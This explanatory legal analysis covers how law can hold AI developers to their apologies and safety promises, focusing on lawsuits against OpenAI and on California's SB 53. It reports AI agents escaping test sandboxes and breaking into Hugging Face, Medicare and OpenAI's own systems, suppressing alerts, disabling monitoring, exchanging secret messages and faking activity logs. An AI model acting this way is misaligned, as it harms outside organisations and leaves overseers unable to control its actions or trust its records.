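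The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises, or whether they were binding. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury on the facts. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported in July that Musk's company xAI had an appeal before the Ninth Circuit in a separate trade secrets case. It said only that Musk had vowed to appeal the OpenAI verdict.

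The case shows that people who delay suing because a developer reassures them risk missing the deadline, since the time limit may already be running. It also shows that lawsuits can bring out evidence that no voluntary report would contain. The trial put hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes on the record, including Brockman's diaries, and more than 50 civic groups cited the new evidence when they asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But few claimants could afford to take a case that far, and even fewer have given the company $38 million, as the plaintiff in this case had.

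### When "we are sorry" is evidence

Federal courts in the United States normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a claimant use a party's own statements against that party. A company's statements include those of its authorised representatives and of employees speaking about their work, so a chief executive's public apology almost always qualifies. The judge can still exclude the apology if it is irrelevant, or if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

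How much the apology proves depends on its wording. A company that says "We are sorry for your loss" concedes nothing, but one that says "We should have warned you in August" concedes that it knew in August and made the wrong choice. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the claim, such as a legal duty to warn and a loss that a warning would have prevented. The company can also argue that it was expressing regret with hindsight.

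Most states have apology laws that keep some apologies out of evidence. Many apply only to doctors and hospitals, and most protect expressions of sympathy but not admissions of fault. California's law covers accidents in general. It keeps out expressions of sympathy made to an injured person or the person's family, but expressly does not protect any statement of fault that comes with them.

Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, shows how hard it can be to separate sympathy from an admission of fault. An 18-year-old killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content, but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In April, Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman apologizes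 for not alerting police* (2026). He also wrote that he could not imagine anything worse than losing a child, which is pure sympathy. But lawyers could argue that his apology for not alerting law enforcement was an admission that OpenAI should have called the police, or that it was only regret about how things turned out. It is also unclear whether California's law would apply, because Altman addressed the letter to a community and the shooting was not an accident in the ordinary sense.

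Whether the letter can help prove liability could depend on where the claimant sues. British Columbia's Apology Act protects an apology in civil cases even when it admits fault, so the letter would be nearly useless as proof of liability in the province's courts. But British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Sam Altman sued over Tumbler Ridge school shooting* (2026). Federal courts usually apply their own rules of evidence, which contain no general protection for apologies.

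Federal Rule of Evidence 408 bars parties from using offers and statements made in settlement talks to prove that a disputed claim is valid. A company that apologises privately in those talks therefore takes less legal risk than one that posts the same words on its website.

### Why later safety fixes are usually inadmissible

Companies often announce repairs along with an apology, and Rule 407 generally bars claimants from using those repairs as evidence of fault. The rule covers any step that would have made an earlier harm less likely. A claimant cannot use such a step to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would help a claimant win in court. A repair is also weak proof of fault, since careful people learn from accidents too.

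If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, it could not use OpenAI's August pause, or its decision to cut models off from the internet, to show that the July test was negligent. But Hugging Face could cite the internet cutoff if OpenAI claimed that it could not have run the test without internet access, or denied controlling the system. The rule also covers only changes made after the harm. If another company suffered a similar intrusion in October, it could use the August changes to show what OpenAI already knew about the danger.

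The rule keeps evidence out of a trial, but it doesn't stop a claimant from demanding documents about a repair before the trial, and many courts refuse to apply the rule to internal investigations of what went wrong. State courts have their own versions. California's is narrower than the federal rule and does not apply when a claimant argues that a product was defective, regardless of whether anyone was careless.

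Rule 407 mostly helps someone trying to enforce a pause. Under the rule, if a developer stops a dangerous training run, its opponents can't use that decision to prove negligence, so fear of liability is a poor excuse for not stopping.

### Do apologies reduce lawsuits or change conduct?

The best evidence on how apologies affect lawsuits comes from medicine and is mixed. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine being injured in an accident and to consider a settlement offer. Of those who received no apology, 52% were inclined to accept. A full apology that took responsibility raised this to 73%, while one that expressed only sympathy lowered it to 35%. The result is striking because some lawyers tell clients to say as little as possible, but the experiment was small and the injuries were imaginary.

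Evidence from real claims is less encouraging. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used malpractice claims from a large national insurer to measure the effects of state apology laws. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for surgeons. One plausible explanation is that some patients learn from an apology about a mistake they would not otherwise have discovered. An earlier study by Ho and Liu (2011), *Does Sorry Work?*, found that the laws sped up settlements, particularly for severe injuries.

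The two studies of real claims measured the effect of laws about apologies, not of apologies themselves. None of the three studies covered technology companies or examined whether an organisation behaved differently after apologising. They therefore give no reason to assume that an AI company's apology will change its conduct. The terms of each apology, and what the company did next, are better evidence.

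### The apology that came with a release

OpenAI made its most legally useful apology in May 2024. It had told departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. After *Vox* exposed the practice, OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

OpenAI also wrote to each former employee. The memo, which CNBC saw, said that the company had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would release former employees from them unless the promise not to criticise was mutual.

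The memo passes the tests that Altman's statement about pace fails. Its recipients were identifiable and its terms were clear. OpenAI was also giving up its own rights, which a company can generally do in writing without receiving anything in return. If OpenAI later sued a former employee for criticising it, she could use the memo in her defence, and if she had spoken out because of the memo, she would also have a strong estoppel argument. The exception for mutual agreements left some people bound, and the memo could not compensate anyone who had stayed silent before it was issued. But former employees could rely on the written release without having to trust that OpenAI's values had changed.

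Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge contained nothing comparable. He wrote that OpenAI would keep working with governments "to help ensure something like this never happens again", but he set no deadline, announced no new rule for contacting the police and offered no compensation. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the letter "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". One victim's family had sued before the letter, and more lawsuits followed it, including the province's in September.

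### Australia

OpenAI's apology to Australia falls between the two. On 18 June 2026, during an internal evaluation, one of its models got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Australians learned of it later that month from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

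The company apologised in writing on 29 September, saying that its models had accessed four government websites without authorisation. It offered staff and expertise to the affected agencies, an Australian taskforce to recommend policies, and credits for cyber defence from a $1 billion fund. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, it also said it was "accountable for showing Australians" that it would follow through. The company did not say who could hold it to account or what would happen if it failed.

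On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it. By then the number of government websites known to be affected had risen to at least five.

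These admissions are much clearer than anything in the Tumbler Ridge letter, but they would be hard to use in an Australian court. Parliamentary privilege prevents courts from relying on evidence given to a committee to prove a case against the witness. The written apology lacks that protection, but New South Wales, like British Columbia, has a law that generally stops civil courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. Investigators can still look for the same facts in OpenAI's logs and emails and in the agencies' own records.

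Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's conduct changed. Kwon said that it now monitors models in real time during testing and alerts affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. He said these changes had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*. Notice of the Medicare breach had come at least ten days, and possibly as many as 40, after its discovery. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An apology alone doesn't explain this effort, since the company was also facing investigations and lawsuits in several places.

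The legal consequences in Australia were still undecided in October. The government had set up a task force to investigate, and was considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law and whether to require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support such a rule. If Parliament passes one, the next company that waits weeks to report a break-in could face a penalty for the delay, even if it apologises.

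## Lawsuits that treat safety claims as deception

A company that breaks a public promise may be liable for deception under American law even if it has not breached a contract. A public official bringing a deception case has to show that a statement was likely to mislead its audience and that it mattered to them, but not that anyone accepted an offer or gave something in return. In 2026 several states, including California, Florida and Texas, sued OpenAI over what it had told the public about safety, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the wider industry.

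### What an attorney general has to prove

The federal standard comes from a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. "Fraudulent" has a looser meaning here than in a criminal trial, because the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general can sue without finding anyone who believed the statement.

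Since California's voters changed the law in 2004, private claimants have been able to sue only if they have lost money or property. That requirement could decide a case that four nonprofits brought on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission, but the cost of the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

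Even for an attorney general, a lot depends on what kind of statement the company made.

False claims about present practice are the easiest to punish, because a court can compare them with the company's records. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of claiming to offer end-to-end encryption when the company held keys that could unlock customers' meetings. Zoom settled and accepted a security programme with regular outside assessments. Altman's statement in September that OpenAI writes safety cases before major reinforcement-learning runs is also a claim about present practice.

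A promise that the company never meant to keep is also a false statement, since making a promise implies an intention to carry it out. But the state has to prove what the company intended when it made the promise. California's Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v Superscope* (1985) that breaking a promise does not by itself prove that the speaker never meant to keep it. For example, budget records showing that OpenAI never planned to set aside the 20% of its compute it pledged in 2023 would show that the pledge was deceptive. If OpenAI did plan to set the compute aside, and product teams later took the chips, the pledge was honest when OpenAI made it.

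A promise that a company made honestly and later dropped is the hardest kind to punish, because it wasn't false when the company made it. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause seems to be such a promise. Nobody has shown that the company was insincere, and it withdrew the pledge openly. An attorney general would have a better case against a company that dropped a promise privately but left it on its website, where it would be a false claim about current policy.

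People who have already given a company something because of its promise also have some protection. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, told customers it would not share their personal information, then changed its policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. The FTC charged in 2004 that this was unfair. A business that signed a long contract with an AI company because of a pause pledge could make a similar argument.

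Deception law can make a company tell the truth about whether it has stopped training, but it will rarely prevent the company from openly starting again.

### California's complaint

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued both the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business.

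The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it had safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. OpenAI also allegedly said that experimental tests took place under strict control and with constant oversight. The introduction paraphrases these assurances, and their exact wording will matter, because "we test in a sandbox" is a much smaller claim than "our models cannot get out".

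Bonta sets several alleged facts against them:

- In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and it continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
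- Agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The delay in discovering the attack is the most damaging of these. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and then learned of a two-day attack from the victim, the claim looks false whether staff ignored the signs or never saw them. Whether staff saw the signs would matter more in a negligence or fraud case.

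Other parts are weaker. Bonta complains that OpenAI removes safety protections from models while experimenting with them, but developers often do this to measure what a model can do, and it misleads nobody if the company discloses it. According to the Associated Press, he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. To prove deception from the monitoring flaw, the state would have to show that the flaw already existed when OpenAI described its monitoring as robust. The research finding is too general to contradict any particular assurance.

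OpenAI's own warnings could help both sides. The state points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports its argument that the July attack was foreseeable. But OpenAI can reply that it repeatedly called its technology dangerous, and so did not mislead anyone into thinking it was safe.

Materiality is another difficulty. Many people choose a chatbot for its price or quality, and OpenAI could argue that nobody chose ChatGPT because of how the company isolates research models. The state's best response is probably to point to business customers, who let OpenAI's agents work on their code and networks and have good reason to care whether the company can control those agents. Hugging Face's harm, though, came from the attack rather than from a misleading statement.

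The rest of the case depends less on what OpenAI said. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the unfair-competition claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which could be unlawful even if OpenAI had never made a safety claim. In its second claim, public nuisance, California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

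California's courts have been fairly open to nuisance claims against businesses. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid marketing. OpenAI could also argue that the July attack is over, whereas lead paint stayed on the walls. The state would reply that the testing continues and that the other incidents show it is still dangerous.

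Bonta is seeking injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the misconduct. Injunctions matter most to anyone interested in a pause, because a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests better, report escapes quickly or stop certain experiments until it has particular safeguards.

### OpenAI's reply

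OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The problem appears to be widespread. The nonprofits' complaint cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. This evidence could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a judge may consider what precautions were reasonable. It is a weak defense against the deception claim, because rivals' poor monitoring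 does not excuse a company that describes its own monitoring inaccurately.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's openness. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could have published those reports and still withheld what Bonta asked for. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the documents, because a judge can penalise a party that refuses to hand over evidence.

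No court had ruled on either claim in the latest reports.

### Why the state did not sue under its AI statute

The caption of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance section. The state brought no separate claim under SB 53, its frontier AI law, or under its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI. It may still be able to use SB 53 within the unfair-competition claim, because a practice that breaks another law counts as "unlawful".

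One likely reason is that the older Unfair Competition Law is easier to use. SB 53 prohibits some misleading statements about AI risk but excuses those a company made reasonably and in good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has no such general exception, and courts have interpreted it for decades.

The 2025 agreement may be harder to apply to a leaking sandbox. The California Attorney General's Office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", but a judge can more easily decide whether OpenAI monitored its tests than whether it gave safety enough priority. Still, Bonta now accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", which is close to saying that the company broke the agreement. He could later ask to add that claim.

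### Florida, Texas and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The case is about ChatGPT and how OpenAI sold it, not research models. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, disgorgement, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

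The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) begins by disputing OpenAI's web page on parental controls ("Not so."). It then reviews OpenAI's marketing, including advertisements aimed at families, a statement that safety is "core to our mission", and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida counters with a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors, and complains that some advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

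The study is better evidence that chatbots are unreliable about the news than that they are unsafe, and it also covered other companies' products. OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's notice that it makes mistakes. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If documents or witnesses support this allegation, the state would have evidence that OpenAI knew its public statements were misleading.

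Florida also named Altman personally. It says he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, chose which features to launch, and approved or controlled the deceptive conduct. A chief executive generally isn't liable for a company's deception just because of the job title. The state has to connect him to it, usually by showing that he took part, or knew about it and could have stopped it. The complaint quotes an unnamed board member who told *The New Yorker* that Altman was "unconstrained by truth". That quote may affect how people see him, but it doesn't show that he approved a misleading advertisement.

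Suing an executive can make a difference even when the company can afford any likely penalty. Altman would have to defend his own decisions, and an injunction could apply to him directly. Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which should help it keep the case in state court.

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to The Post Newspaper. He accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while failing to protect Texans, including children. Parts of his announcement match Florida's complaint almost word for word, including a long list of harms that begins with mass shooters. The two states are clearly relying on much the same legal theory. A ruling in one state would not bind the other's courts, but the losing side's lawyers would have to persuade those courts not to follow it.

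At least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot by the time California filed, the Associated Press reported. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while pretending to be compassionate. OpenAI replied in October that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. Families have brought private injury suits over some of the same harms.

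California's case is the most relevant to promises about slowing down, because it tests whether a state can use deception law against claims about work inside a laboratory. The other states mostly challenge how OpenAI described a product people were already using, although Florida has also asked a judge to halt ChatGPT's development.

### The Federal Trade Commission

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can demand documents from all the companies at once, which no single state has tried to do. It could then compare what each company told the public about its pauses with that company's logs.

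The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under its general law. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v FTC* that the agency also cannot use its main route into federal court to recover consumers' money. It can still obtain an order, often by settlement, that requires the company to change its conduct. Breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation.

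In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and accepted an order from the agency. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order. An AI company that settled over a misleading safety claim could likewise become legally bound to do what it had previously only said it was doing.

Whether the FTC will go that far depends partly on politics. Its head helps lead the federal AI task force, and President Trump has said he does not want to slow the industry down. Many investigations also end without an accusation.

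### How much OpenAI could have to pay

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants and 80 incidents, that comes to $400,000. In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that is right, the company takes in $400,000 about every three minutes.

But an incident is not the same as a violation. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 cases are ones OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's public statement called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", while his complaint says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. An agent that left its sandbox and did nothing else might not have broken any law, while a single attack could involve hundreds of unauthorised intrusions. For the deception claim, what matters is the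 misleading statements and who received them. The total changes enormously with the unit:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading statement | 20 (assumed) | $100,000 | 45 seconds |
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| An agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 26 minutes |
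| A Californian who received a misleading statement | 1 million (assumed) | $5 billion | 26 days |

California courts have often counted violations by the number of people a false claim reached. In *People v Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on how many people received the false claims, not on how many false claims each person heard. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation and based many of the violations on how widely the company had distributed its marketing materials.

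A $5 billion penalty is still unlikely. Someone who signed up for ChatGPT did not necessarily read a post about sandboxes, so the state would need evidence of how many people the contested statements reached. The $2,500 is also a maximum, and judges consider how serious and deliberate the misconduct was and how much the defendant can pay. Florida's limit is higher, at $10,000, but Florida, unlike California, must show that the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

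Disgorgement could in theory cost OpenAI more than the penalties. But the models in the July test were experimental, and it would be hard to work out how much profit the company made by testing them carelessly.

### Misleading investors

Investors can also sue over false safety claims. Federal securities law prohibits material misstatements in connection with the sale of any security, including shares in a private company. Investors who rely on the general anti-fraud rule have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused them to lose money.

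The case against Boeing shows how a company's safety claims after an accident can be treated as deception. After the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, in 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, alleged that Boeing already knew one of the plane's control systems posed a safety problem. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive agreed to pay $1 million, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

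The rules become stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement describing its business, main risks and important legal disputes. If that document contains a material misstatement, investors can generally recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Many listed companies have federal protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection does not cover a first public offering.

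Such a document could reveal a lot that a frontier developer's voluntary posts leave out. The company might have to explain any significant loss of revenue caused by pauses. It would have to describe significant investigations and any agreements with regulators that substantially restricted its business. It also could not safely describe escapes by its models as only a future risk if 80 had already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning about possible security problems without disclosing a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network.

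A registration statement would also let outsiders compare what a company tells investors with what it tells the public. A chief executive who promises the public restraint may be tempted to assure investors that development will stay fast. If the company tells investors that nothing will delay its next models while publicly claiming to have slowed down, it has probably misled one of the two groups.

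But securities law protects people who buy shares. It could make a company pay damages for hiding a pause as easily as for falsely claiming one, and the money would go to shareholders, not to the businesses whose computers the models attacked. It would not usually require a company to continue a pause.

### Puffery, free speech and federal pre-emption

OpenAI's most useful defence for many of the quoted statements is puffery, the rule that vague boasts are not factual claims. "Safety is core to our mission", for example, is hard to prove true or false. Altman's "Ph.D. level experts" line is more specific, but a judge might still treat it as sales talk. A claim that staff constantly oversee every test is much easier to challenge, because one unsupervised test would contradict it.

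Courts also consider the context. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke, because the code was aspirational. But after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 workers in 2010, a federal judge let investors sue over the company's safety claims. Massey had emphasised safety repeatedly and cited accident figures as support. Developers that publish long safety frameworks and test results look more like Massey than Hewlett-Packard.

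OpenAI's statement that it would resume training only when it was "confident" in its safeguards is an opinion, which the law treats differently from a boast. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share offering, that an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or omits facts showing that the opinion lacks the basis investors would assume it had. If OpenAI had restarted training while its security team was warning that the safeguards were inadequate, its statement of confidence could have been misleading. There is no public evidence that this happened.

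Free speech law strongly protects companies when they argue about policy, but gives them little protection when they mislead people about their own business. The leading California case is *Kasky v Nike* (2002), also brought under the Unfair Competition Law. Nike had defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters. The California Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech, because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included likely customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the main question.

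Under *Kasky*, Altman's argument that the industry should slow down would probably be protected opinion, but his description of what OpenAI does before a training run would probably be commercial speech. OpenAI could reply that a technical report for researchers isn't advertising, though the strength of that argument would depend on the document.

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an order by itself cannot cancel a state statute. To use pre-emption as a defence, the company needs a federal law, or a valid regulation under one, that conflicts with the state's. The White House Accord is a weak basis for this defence because it is voluntary.

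The states also benefit from relying on old laws that apply to every business. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in 2025, made exceptions for some generally applicable laws. OpenAI would have a stronger argument against an injunction that set detailed rules for training frontier models, because a judge in San Francisco would be regulating technology that people use across the country.

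### Would companies stop making promises?

The most serious policy objection is that companies will promise less if the government punishes them for breaking their word. Nike's experience partly supports this. After losing in California's Supreme Court, the company withheld its next corporate responsibility report and blamed the case. It settled in 2003 and published a new report in 2005 that listed its suppliers' factories. The lawsuit seems to have discouraged Nike from reporting for a while, but pressure from customers and campaigners continued after the case ended.

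AI companies have similar reasons to keep talking about their safeguards. Large customers want to know how a supplier controls its agents, and governments want evidence before they trust a model with sensitive work. A developer that refused to say anything would lose some of that business.

Deception law is also less harsh on promises than the objection assumes. A company faces little legal risk if it means what it says and promptly announces when it changes its mind. Those most at risk claim to be doing something they are not, and the law is meant to discourage such claims.

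A more convincing version of the objection is that companies will keep making promises but make them vaguer. An investigator could check whether Anthropic kept its promised 14-day wait, but it would be nearly impossible to prove that a company broke a commitment to "responsible pacing." Lawyers who want to avoid lawsuits will therefore prefer vague promises. Attorneys general can reduce this effect by concentrating on false claims about present practice and leaving honest changes of plan alone, but only a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans can make them say anything precise.

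## Laws that oblige developers to follow their own safety plans

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe it truthfully. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be, and companies still decide what goes into their frameworks. They used to publish these documents voluntarily, but they can now face a penalty in California for not following them.

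This approach is attractive because legislators don't have to decide what counts as a safe model, which researchers dispute. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the idea as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules, without freezing a valuable technology. The drawback is that these laws require little of a company whose safety plan contains few commitments.

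### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

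SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, such as a model that evades oversight. But the law does not set any of the thresholds or require a rule about when to stop a training run.

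If a company includes such a rule in its framework, the rule becomes enforceable, because SB 53 requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks. Suppose Anthropic's framework contained the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November. If the company used a new model to improve future ones on day ten, California could seek a penalty. SB 53 would not require the company to wait if the promise appeared only in an essay.

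SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later demand it.

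Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. For this purpose, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.
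- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

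Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would earn $1 million in about seven and a half minutes. The law doesn't say how to count violations, so a missing safeguard might count as one violation or as one for each day it was missing. The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

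Late amendments weakened the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the good-faith exception.

SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. However, he could use a breach of SB 53 to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and an injunction would be more useful than the penalty for enforcing a pause.

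### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Hugging Face found that the agents in the July attack had accessed five customer datasets, and it reported no effect on its other customer-facing models or software, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The attack injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met the definition of deception.

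Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack. They concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report it. One reason was that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. METR's August report found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. A model that falsifies its log is deceiving whoever relies on the log to monitor it. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the company was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer.

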